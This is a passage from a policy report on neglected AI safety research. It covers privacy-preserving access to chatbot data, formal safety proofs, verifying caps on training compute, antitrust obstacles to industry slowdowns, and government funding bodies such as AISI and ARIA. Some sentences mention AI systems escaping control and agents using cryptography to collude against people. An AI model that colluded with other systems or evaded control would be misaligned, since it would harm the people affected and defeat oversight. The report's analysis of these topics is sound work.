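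Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, approved researchers studying risks to society have been able to request unpublished data from the largest online platforms, including social media, and search engines since October 2025. The rule covers a chatbot only if it counts as one of those services. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires much less disclosure. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service, which will give the public the number of referrals but no information about what happened to those users.

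The main objection is privacy, as Character.AI's auction showed. The company's records cover more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, and include conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale. "Children trusted these chatbots with their innermost thoughts and deepest fears," said Maryland Attorney General Anthony Brown. Character.AI has since said that it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. Removing names from such conversations is not enough to protect privacy, because people mention their schools, illnesses and friends. Each additional copy of the data also increases the risk of theft.

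One reply is to release statistics that hide individuals. Suppose researchers want to know how many users show signs of dependence. For each user, the company's software tosses a coin. On heads it records the true answer, and on tails it records yes or no at random, so a single record reveals little about the user. If 2% of users are dependent, about 26% of the records will be yes. Random answers account for 25 points of this, so researchers subtract those and double the remaining point to get 2%.

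The estimate will usually be within about half a percentage point of the truth with 100,000 users, but it could easily be off by eight points with 500 very heavy users. Emotional dependence seems to be concentrated in such small groups, so this kind of protection makes estimates least accurate for the users researchers most need to measure precisely.

Another option is for the company to run the researchers' software on its own computers and release only the totals, much as Phang and colleagues did with their classifiers. This avoids making another copy of the conversations, but outsiders have to trust the company to run the software on all the right records. An auditor with deeper access could check a sample. Researchers could also ask users to donate their own chat histories, which only requires the company to provide a way to download them. Users who are ashamed of their conversations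 would probably be less likely to volunteer.

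## Safer designs and agreements to slow down

A study of how chatbots affect their users might lead a developer to change its product, but other research could show that the developer should sell a different kind of product or wait before building the next one. If engineers could prove that some AI systems were safe, customers and regulators might start to require such a proof, which no large chatbot has today. If companies could check whether a rival had limited its training, a developer could no longer refuse to slow down on the grounds that its rivals would cheat.

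### Proving that a system is safe

Developers mostly make a model safer by testing it and correcting what goes wrong. Testing can't cover every situation, so it gives no guarantee about the ones nobody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes an alternative with three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states precisely which outcomes are acceptable
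- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking by others, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a 100-litre tank of acid. In the world model, the AI chooses how much acid to add each minute, and a drain removes between 2 and 6 litres. The specification requires the tank to hold no more than 100 litres at the end of each minute. A small program blocks any choice that would leave more than 100 litres in the tank if the drain removed only 2.

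The tank starts with less than 100 litres. The program always assumes the slowest possible drain, so if the tank is within the limit at the end of one minute, it will also be within it at the end of the next. The level therefore never exceeds 100 litres, whatever the AI chooses. This proof depends only on the program that blocks bad choices, so nobody needs to understand how the AI chooses.

The proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model leaves out blockages and the drain gets blocked, the program will still let the AI add 2 litres a minute to a full tank, and the acid will overflow. Engineers can add blockages to the model if they know how often blockages happen. If one occurs on at most one day in 100,000, the chance of an overflow in ten years is at most 3.65%. Under the paper's definition, a limit on the probability of failure also counts as a guarantee.

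### Specifying safety in the open world

Critics reply that the dangers people worry about most are much harder to specify and model than a tank of acid. A general assistant answers medical questions, writes software and sends emails to strangers. Nobody can write "do no harm" as an equation, and a world model for such an assistant would have to predict how people will react to what it tells them. Andrew Dickson argued similarly in a LessWrong post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), that a proof is about symbols, and that most serious threats from AI involve physical and social systems too complex to model well enough.

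Supporters answer that the world model doesn't have to be complete. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, how much detail it needs depends on the specification and where people use the system. An AI that balances an electricity grid needs a model of power lines and generators, and engineers already know which voltages are dangerous. People also don't have to write every world model by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their environment from experience while building a simplified version that a computer can analyse formally. It cites earlier work that measured how much the simplified version differs from the detailed one. But an agent that had never seen a blocked drain might leave it out of both models.

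The reply is convincing for machines with a narrow job, but not for the general assistant. A developer that accepted it would sell many limited systems, each with its own proof, and give up the main attraction of its current product, a single model that does almost everything. This is a stronger reason for companies to neglect the subject than the difficulty of the mathematics, and it is consistent with the 2024 forecast by Delaney and colleagues that safety by design would stay neglected.

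### Research outside the companies

The largest public programme on guaranteed safety is Safeguarded AI, run by ARIA, the British research agency that also helped pay for Google DeepMind's call on multi-agent safety. David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, was its first programme director. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's budget as £59 million. Teams at Oxford, York, Edinburgh and other universities, and some independent researchers, have worked on languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proofs that a computer can check quickly. Such a language would help every developer equally and has few customers so far, so no single company has much reason to pay for it.

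ARIA's programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check the plans of other AI systems before they acted in critical settings. It now aims to use "fleets of AI agents" to model and verify critical software and the machines that software controls, and its open funding is for cybersecurity. The mathematics is much the same, but the goal has changed from making AI safe to using AI to make other things safe. Companies have more reason to pay for the newer plan because they can sell the agents that do the verifying.

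Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, works on theory that might apply to the models companies already build. It is led by Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before anyone trains an AI far more capable than people, Resolution wants to have reasons to expect that the AI will behave well. It argues that researchers at the companies mostly react to problems as they appear, using methods that work but give little insight into when they will fail.

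Resolution hopes for results such as an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low if training is long enough and uses enough data. Suppose theorists proved that this chance is at most 1,000 divided by the square root of the number of training examples. The limit would be 10% with 100 million examples and 0.1% with a trillion. In practice they might prove only that the chance eventually falls, without finding the 1,000, and a developer then couldn't tell how much training was enough. Resolution does not expect to prove such guarantees for neural networks, which all the large developers sell. It hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

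Irving and his colleagues considered joining an AI company, which would have given them easier access to models. They stayed out partly because "we might need to yell". If they find only evidence that the problem is very hard, they can say so more loudly from outside. They also said that safety research at the companies has narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that urgent work on the next model tends to draw in people hired to do something else. The first reason is about incentives, but the second would apply at any company in a hurry, even one that didn't care about profit.

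Resolution had little trouble finding money. In July, it announced a $160 million grant from the donor Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how many people Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's chief executive told Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication, that it was the organisation's largest grant for technical AI safety.

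Experienced researchers may be scarcer than money. Many of the first staff came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that was already working on the theory of how neural networks learn. The grant lets them work faster and at a larger scale, but some of them would have done similar research anyway. Resolution admits that it may make it harder for other new organisations to hire experienced researchers. It also still depends on the AI companies, because it needs their best models to automate its research, and they may refuse to share these with an organisation whose security they don't trust.

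### What Anthropic paid to prove

Companies do pay for proofs that are useful to them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with a company called Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Experts once needed years to verify software like this.

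The project began because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in software, so the usual defences no longer suffice. Anthropic's own models increase this danger to the public, and the libraries belong to other people, so the project was more than routine product testing. But it also showed customers that Claude could do valuable work that few human experts can do.

The specification was also unusually easy to write. One proof shows that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A memory error has an exact definition, and programs run on systems that people designed and documented. No such definition exists for Claude's behavior, and the project proves nothing about how Claude will behave. The project therefore supports both sides of the argument about guaranteed safety, because it shows that AI can make proof easy enough for ordinary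 use, but also that a company will start with the properties that are easiest to specify and most useful to its customers.

### Checking a promise to limit training

If nobody can prove the next model will be safe, developers could wait until they understand it better. A company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Fortune reported that the developers wanted neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Some experts suggested a treaty like those on nuclear weapons.

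Most verification proposals rely on the fact that training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computation, which requires specialised chips. Suppose an agreement bans any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. The table shows how long it would take to exceed the limit with a hidden stock of these chips, and about how much electricity they would use, including cooling.

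| Hidden chips | Time to reach the limit | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |

Inspectors could ignore a few hundred missing chips, but not tens of thousands. Newer chips are several times faster, so a cheater would need fewer of them.

**Counting chips.** One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could start from its production records and follow each chip by serial number to the data centre that uses it. This would reveal whether a large number of chips had gone missing, but not how the rest were being used. Inspectors would also have to account for chips already sold, which governments have struggled to track. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers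 took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. By the arithmetic in the table, 10,000 chips could break the limit within a year, and 140,000 could break it within a month.

**Inspecting data centres.** A site that uses 140 megawatts needs a large power connection and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images. A site that uses 14 megawatts looks like many ordinary data centres, so inspectors would need a tip-off or electricity records to find it. Inside a building, they can count the chips and look at the cables between them. Training a large model usually requires fast connections among thousands of chips, while answering users' questions needs much smaller groups. An agreement could therefore limit how fast small groups of chips exchange data with each other, so that the site could serve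 customers but would be slow at training. The distinction between training and ordinary use is becoming less reliable, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the good attempts, and most of that work looks like ordinary use.

**Checking records of computation.** Inspectors need records to find out what a known chip has been doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would also record each training run's data, settings and earlier versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask which declared run had produced each snapshot. They could repeat a short part of that run to check whether the result matched.

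A few random checks of this kind can catch a large violation. If a banned run used 20,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, checking 20 chips at random would find at least one chip used in the run 98.8% of the time. But the method works only for chips the inspectors know about, and only if the company can't tamper with the part that saves the snapshots. Two honest runs of the same calculation can also give slightly different numbers on different machines, so inspectors have to allow some mismatch, but not enough for a company to hide a banned run. The records also contain a developer's most valuable secrets, so either every company must trust the inspectors, or the checks must run on a sealed machine that reports only whether the company passed.

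None of these methods measures how dangerous a model is. If better techniques halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after four years a developer could obey a fixed limit and still build a model that would have needed 16 times the limit at the start. An agreement would have to lower the limit regularly or combine it with tests of what the models can do.

Much of the published work on verification comes from nonprofits and universities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a long survey of possible methods in 2024, and researchers at Oxford led another in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has held a grant round for secure hardware that could enforce such rules. Chip makers could do the engineering best, but they have little wish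 to help limit demand for their chips. They do respond to government pressure. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in, after American politicians demanded action on smuggling.

Developers that say they would slow down if others did should value research on verification highly, because without it nobody can trust their offer. But each would gain just as much if somebody else paid for the research. A developer that makes the offer only for its reputation is better off if verification remains impossible. Spending on verification would therefore be a fairly good test of whether a company's offer is sincere.

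### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

In the United States, an agreement to slow down may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as fixing prices, without asking why the companies made them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Safety is hard to count under this test because it is not a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the court refused to accept a defense based on the dangers of competition itself.

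On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry had to slow down so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He asked the US government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman agreed about the pace but wrote that OpenAI did not need "an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin the work" of giving the public confidence in its safety. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

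Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this made the subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

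*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs challenging the pact rely almost entirely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent. The chemical makers Wagner describes ran a similar risk when they studied their own products.

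It is uncertain whether the statements amount to an agreement. Executives can share an opinion without promising each other anything, and "Dario is right" doesn't commit Musk's company to any action or date. The plaintiffs' better evidence is a remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That work may be lawful if it was about how to test models, but the companies face more legal risk if it was about when to release them.

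The companies could owe large sums because courts triple damages in Sherman Act cases. If slower progress made a subscription worth $2 less per month to each of 10 million people, a year's damages would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million. Liability that large can make lawyers cautious even when the case is weak.

The companies have found little support in Washington. Some senators tried to create an antitrust exemption, but Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the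 request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). According to that article, the companies wanted a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, much more than the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

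Antitrust experts were less hostile to cooperation but not much more supportive of an exemption. Without attributing comments to individuals, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports a panel's views on how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Most thought existing law could separate honest safety work from collusion, but that government guidance would help. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Another cited the engineers' case and warned that if officials could excuse a restraint on competition because it made people safer, they would soon hear the same argument for every other good cause. At least one was open to a formal exemption.

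A company can already describe its plan to the Department of Justice, which states in a business review letter whether it intends to sue. The letters can be slow, and one of the experts asked for prompt ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, points out that the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them. The FTC and the Department of Justice have since asked for views on new guidelines, and the institute wants them to cover AI safety. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The EU offers even less guidance, Constantin notes, because it stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

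Antitrust law probably does more to explain why companies haven't agreed to slow down than why they haven't done the missing research. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of investigation may deter even joint safety testing and information sharing. But Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings, all without an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Research on how several developers' agents behave together, or on how to verify a limit on training, doesn't delay anyone's product. Developers could fund both now, while the courts decide whether they may agree to slow down.

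## What governments study and pay for

The blood pressure trial took place because a government agency paid for a comparison that drug makers had little reason to run. Several governments now have bodies that could do the same for AI, and they pay for some research that companies neglect. But much of their money goes to testing companies' models, or to research on dangers that companies already study, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

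The table separates money for research from money for testing particular models. The sums cover different periods, so they can't simply be added up.

| Body or programme | Sum and period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | £60m a year, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Testing and research |
| Alignment Project, led by AISI | £27m, first round | Research |
| AISI's systemic safety grants | £4m, first round | Research |
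| Scaling Trust, run by ARIA | Nearly £50m, whole programme | Research, tools and prizes |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10m, 2024 fiscal year, under its earlier name | Mostly testing and standards |
| US National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9m, 2023 | Research |
| EU AI Office, safety contracts | €9.08m, tendered in 2025 | Testing |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years from 2024 | Mostly research |

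AISI's regular budget is shrinking slightly. In October 2025, the British science ministry, DSIT, published plans to give the institute £66m for 2025/26 and then £60m a year, enough "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). If prices rise by 2% a year, £60m in 2029/30 will buy what about £57m buys in 2026/27. Over the same years, the budget of the research agency ARIA grows from £184m to £400m. HM Treasury has since promised AISI another £120m, without stating a period (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, that would add £40m a year.

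### The British institute's agenda

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade body techUK dates to May 2025 in techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), lists six areas of risk. They are cyberattacks, science that could help someone make a weapon, crime, AI systems that escape control, effects on society, and influence over people. Several lines in it concern questions that companies have little reason to study:

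- On agents with different principals, AISI wants to model "instability in markets or communications resulting from multiple AI agents interacting".
- On users and society, it names overreliance on AI and one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots that leave people open to manipulation.
- On competitors' models, it is looking for ways to limit misuse of open-weight models.
- On safer designs, it wants asymptotic guarantees that a model will be honest, the kind of proof that Resolution is also working on.

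The agenda doesn't mention the risk of many systems making the same mistake, or how to verify compliance with a limit on training. AISI may still study these questions, because it withholds details of its work on dangerous science and says it can't publish all its objectives. The agenda's work on society was new in 2025, and most of the methods it describes in detail are for testing and controlling individual models.

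The AI Security Institute (AISI) shows its priorities more clearly in its grants than in its agenda. For its systemic safety grants, it asked for research on risks between two agents and on "an ecosystem of AI agents". More than 300 applicants competed for 20 grants of up to £200,000, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Three grants went to researchers at Edinburgh, King's College London and Leeds to study how agents compete or cooperate. A fourth went to researchers at Nottingham to study how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. Such research would have been useful after the attack on Hugging Face. Other grants cover operators' skills and the use of AI in courts, hospitals and local government.

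The three projects on interacting agents received at most £600,000 between them. The Alignment Project's first round was 45 times that amount. It pays for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, which much of the companies' own safety research also covers. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the systemic grants would grow from £4m to £8.5m, which would still be less than a third of the Alignment Project's funding.

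Some of the Alignment Project's grants supported work that a developer would be unlikely to fund. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is designing an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. A developer that sells agents has little use for such a design. In another project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and limits on an AI's memory affect its behaviour.

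Companies paid for part of the Alignment Project. OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also belong to the coalition of funders. The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the selection, and OpenAI said its money would not affect which projects won, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project*. The project received more than 800 applications and funded about one in thirteen, so plenty of people were willing to do the research. AISI announced that a second round would open in summer 2026, but its website for *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

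### Scaling Trust

The clearest government programme on AI agents that act for different people or organisations is ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. Its thesis is that agents could make it cheaper to find a supplier, agree terms and make sure both sides keep to them, if people could trust the agents to deal with strangers. Each agent would have to understand what its user wants, be capable enough for the task, and coordinate with agents whose goals conflict with its own. ARIA leaves the first two problems mainly to industry and other programmes, and funds work on coordination.

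ARIA's reasons resemble the argument from incentives. It thinks problems among many agents are neglected compared with problems in a single agent. It also wants a neutral place to test for them, and believes no single developer or other profit-making organisation could run one.

The programme relies heavily on two technologies. Programmable cryptography lets computers calculate with data that stays encrypted. Secure hardware runs a program in a protected part of a chip and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Suppose one agent will sell a house for at least £280,000 and another can pay up to £300,000. Each gives its limit to a program on a secure chip, and the program reports to both that a deal is possible. If the buyer could pay only £270,000, the program would report no deal and erase both figures, so neither agent could use the other's exact limit in a later negotiation.

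ARIA lists seven projects that are building tools. A team from Cambridge and the SINE Foundation is working on shared cryptographic infrastructure. A team at Edinburgh is developing an agent that can reason about the security of the rules agents use to deal with each other, and a project called Dovetail aims to design such rules automatically. A second Cambridge team is putting hidden signatures into robots' movements. Of the other three projects, one covers data from automated factories, one covers agents that audit cryptographic protocols, and one is named HAMMER. Two more teams are working on theory, studying whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself and how a model could learn to give a checkable proof with each answer.

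ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3m. ARIA planned to fund four to six tool-building teams, three theory research centres and four to twelve other theory teams. So far it has funded more tool-building than planned and much less theory, though it continues to award grants every quarter.

Most of these projects build something that would make dealings between agents safer, rather than measure how agents from different companies behave now. The Arena comes closer to measuring that. ARIA describes it as a physical space in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, and the best teams will share a prize fund of several million pounds. Teams could enter agents built on different companies' models, which Anthropic's experiments with copies of Claude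 did not include. Andon Labs, which made Vending Bench, is helping to build the Arena. ARIA now expects to open it in early 2027, rather than in the third quarter of 2026 as first planned.

ARIA does not expect the programme to fund ways to identify agents, although it says identity is necessary for recourse and for tracing what happened. Reliable identity would help a victim of another company's agent trace the harm, which would raise *a* in the formula from the first section and give developers a reason to do more of the research themselves. The $10 million call that ARIA supports with Google DeepMind and others does include identity.

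ARIA will mainly judge success by whether agents can coordinate at least as well as people when the agents have private information, competing goals and no reason to trust each other. This measures usefulness, and an agent could pass the test while helping its owner cheat outsiders. ARIA acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography may help them collude against people. The Arena could test for this if its organisers scored harm to bystanders as well as profit.

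### The United States, the European Union and others

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concentrates on national security. The Trump administration gave the centre its current name in June 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones under this mandate. In February 2026 it also began an initiative on standards for agents, including how they identify themselves and work across different companies' systems. These standards will be better if someone first tests how agents behave together.

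In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress must provide the money in a separate law. But writing the centre into law would make it harder for a later administration to close or redirect it.

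The National Science Foundation (NSF), by contrast, funds nearly every field of science and lets researchers propose many of the questions themselves. Congress gave it $8.75 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. It helped pay for three of the four main studies of correlated failure described earlier, although it had no agenda that named the problem. In 2023 its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which Open Philanthropy supported, awarded $10.9 million for AI systems that researchers could show to be safe by proof or rigorous evidence.

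That kind of open funding is now less secure. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that federal research spending is set to fall in 2027, even as the government puts $5 billion into using AI for science. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, Congress has not settled the 2027 budgets, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

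The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so its spending on safety is mainly for testing. Its €9.08 million of contracts cover risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and wider effects on society. The code of practice that helps developers comply with the rules also lists a tendency to collude with other AI systems as a possible source of danger. The EU pays for most research separately, through its €93.5 billion Horizon Europe programme, which includes work on making AI more robust and easier to explain.

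Canada's institute funds Canadian researchers and contributes to the Alignment Project. Singapore's contribution is more diplomatic. After a 2025 conference there, researchers from several countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a list of safety priorities. The list identifies areas where competitors would all gain from cooperating, as rival aircraft makers do when they share information about accidents.

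### The agendas set against the six cases

The table covers only the agendas and programmes described here. "Funded" means that the body has paid for at least one relevant project or test, and "named" means that it has raised the question without a dedicated project. Safer designs and agreements to slow down have separate rows because governments treat them so differently. A dash means that the NSF has no dedicated programme, but its funding is too broad to infer anything from that.

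| Question | AISI | ARIA | CAISI | NSF | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents from different companies | Funded | Funded | Named | – | Named |
| Harm to another company | Funded | Named | Absent | – | Named |
| Many systems failing alike | Absent | Absent | Absent | Funded | Absent |
| Dangers in competitors' models | Funded | Absent | Funded | – | Funded |
| Effects on users and society | Funded | Named | Absent | – | Funded |
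| Safer designs | Funded | Funded | Absent | Funded | Absent |
| Checking a limit on training | Named | Absent | Absent | – | Absent |

Governments have noticed most of these questions. Dangers in competitors' models get the most consistent attention, probably because a government that tests one company's model can easily run the same tests on another's. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and the Alignment Project give substantial support to safer designs.

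The table counts both the Nottingham grant of at most £200,000 and a programme of nearly £50m as "funded". Only the NSF has clearly paid for research on correlated failure, and no body in the table has a funded project on checking a limit on training. The UK has come closest to funding such a project. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published jointly with AISI, promises support for methods of checking companies' claims about how they developed and tested their systems. It gives no sum, and such methods would not necessarily cover a limit on training.

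### Why public money leaves gaps

Security strongly influences what governments fund. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The October 2026 package contains £165m for biosecurity, £130m for cyber defence, and £10m a year for research on how AI will change jobs.

Governments have good reasons to study weapons and cyberattacks. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put them among the most severe risks, and governments have secret intelligence that companies lack. Developers study these subjects too, but that alone doesn't make government funding wasteful. Governments are also drawn to these subjects because spies, soldiers and health officials already work for agencies that can ask for a budget. No agency is responsible for people gradually losing their skills,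 or for twenty banks turning down the same borrower.

Changes of government also make long studies risky. The American and British institutes both changed their names and priorities within two years of their creation. The blood pressure trial ran for eight years under two presidents, but it belonged to an established health institute with steady funding. A study that followed chatbot users for eight years would need similar protection.

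Governments also struggle to match companies' pay. AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, while leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. If AISI paid each of 100 technical staff £500,000, their salaries would take £50m of its regular £60m budget. In its thesis, ARIA asks whether AI specialists might be too expensive for parts of Scaling Trust. AISI has still recruited more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Keeping them is also difficult, and many of Resolution's first employees came from AISI's alignment team.

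Finally, governments depend on companies for access. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *About* lists testing of unreleased models and "privileged access" to companies' development methods among its resources. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and DSIT's 2025 announcement of the institute's "reset" included a statement from Anthropic's chief executive about continuing to work closely with it. Companies that give access voluntarily can withdraw it, so a government institute that wants to see the next model has the same reason for tact as METR. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether AISI had softened a finding or avoided a question for this reason.

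### The biosecurity laboratory

The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab shows how companies can influence a public agenda without controlling it. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced the lab on 24 October, with £100m of public money and contributions worth up to £200m from two developers. OpenAI will provide £100m in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100m in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research.

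*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies' share is not cash. They are giving credits, which can be spent only on their own services. If, for example, a developer spends 40p to supply £1 worth of its model at the normal price, the £200m in credits would cost the two companies about £80m. Scientists would also get used to working with the companies' products. The lab could not use the credits to pay a biologist, buy a sequencing machine or test a competitor's model.

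The donated credits affect which studies are easiest to do. The lab will start by detecting new biological threats early and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments. Both projects are valuable and can use the donors' models. But most of the credits are of no use to a scientist who suspects that a simple statistical program would detect outbreaks just as well. And a scientist may need a donor's permission to examine the newest version of its model for signs that it makes biological weapons easier to develop.

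The lab's remit includes biological risks that AI creates, but AISI already tests models for them, so it may make sense for the lab to concentrate on defence. The lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government hopes that donors will also support it. But its independence will depend partly on whether a company can withdraw credits after an unwelcome result, which the announcement leaves open. Stan notes that the announcement also named no director, site or start date, and gave no period for the public money. Nvidia also pledged $250m of computing power to British AI safety research the same month.

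One safeguard would be to reserve part of the £100m for questions that the companies would not choose and let scientists outside the lab select them. Another would be to fix the credits for several years in advance, so that a company could not withdraw them in response to a bad finding.

### What cooperation buys

The main argument for working with companies is that they can provide things nobody else can, such as access to a model before its release. A government that waits until a model is on sale learns about its dangers at the same time as the people who might exploit them. AISI's early access gives developers time to fix faults before release. AISI also tested early versions of the filters Anthropic built to stop people from misusing its models. A biosecurity lab might also need the strongest models for its own work, and would otherwise have to buy them with public money.

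This argument is strongest for unreleased models and much weaker for several of the neglected questions. Much of the research on correlated failure and on agents from different companies needs only public data or ordinary paid access, and research on tracking chips doesn't require access to any model. Governments could fund all of this without a developer's permission, but research that uses usage logs or incident records would need it.

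Governments can instead require access by law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Compulsory access works better for getting records than for getting the company's help, because a company that complies unwillingly may interpret each request narrowly, and its engineers may not explain a strange result as they would to a partner.

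The UK's Cabinet Office is looking at how companies could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and is planning how to respond to incidents involving agents. A duty to report promptly would have helped Australia after the Medicare breach.

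## What universities and donors study and pay for

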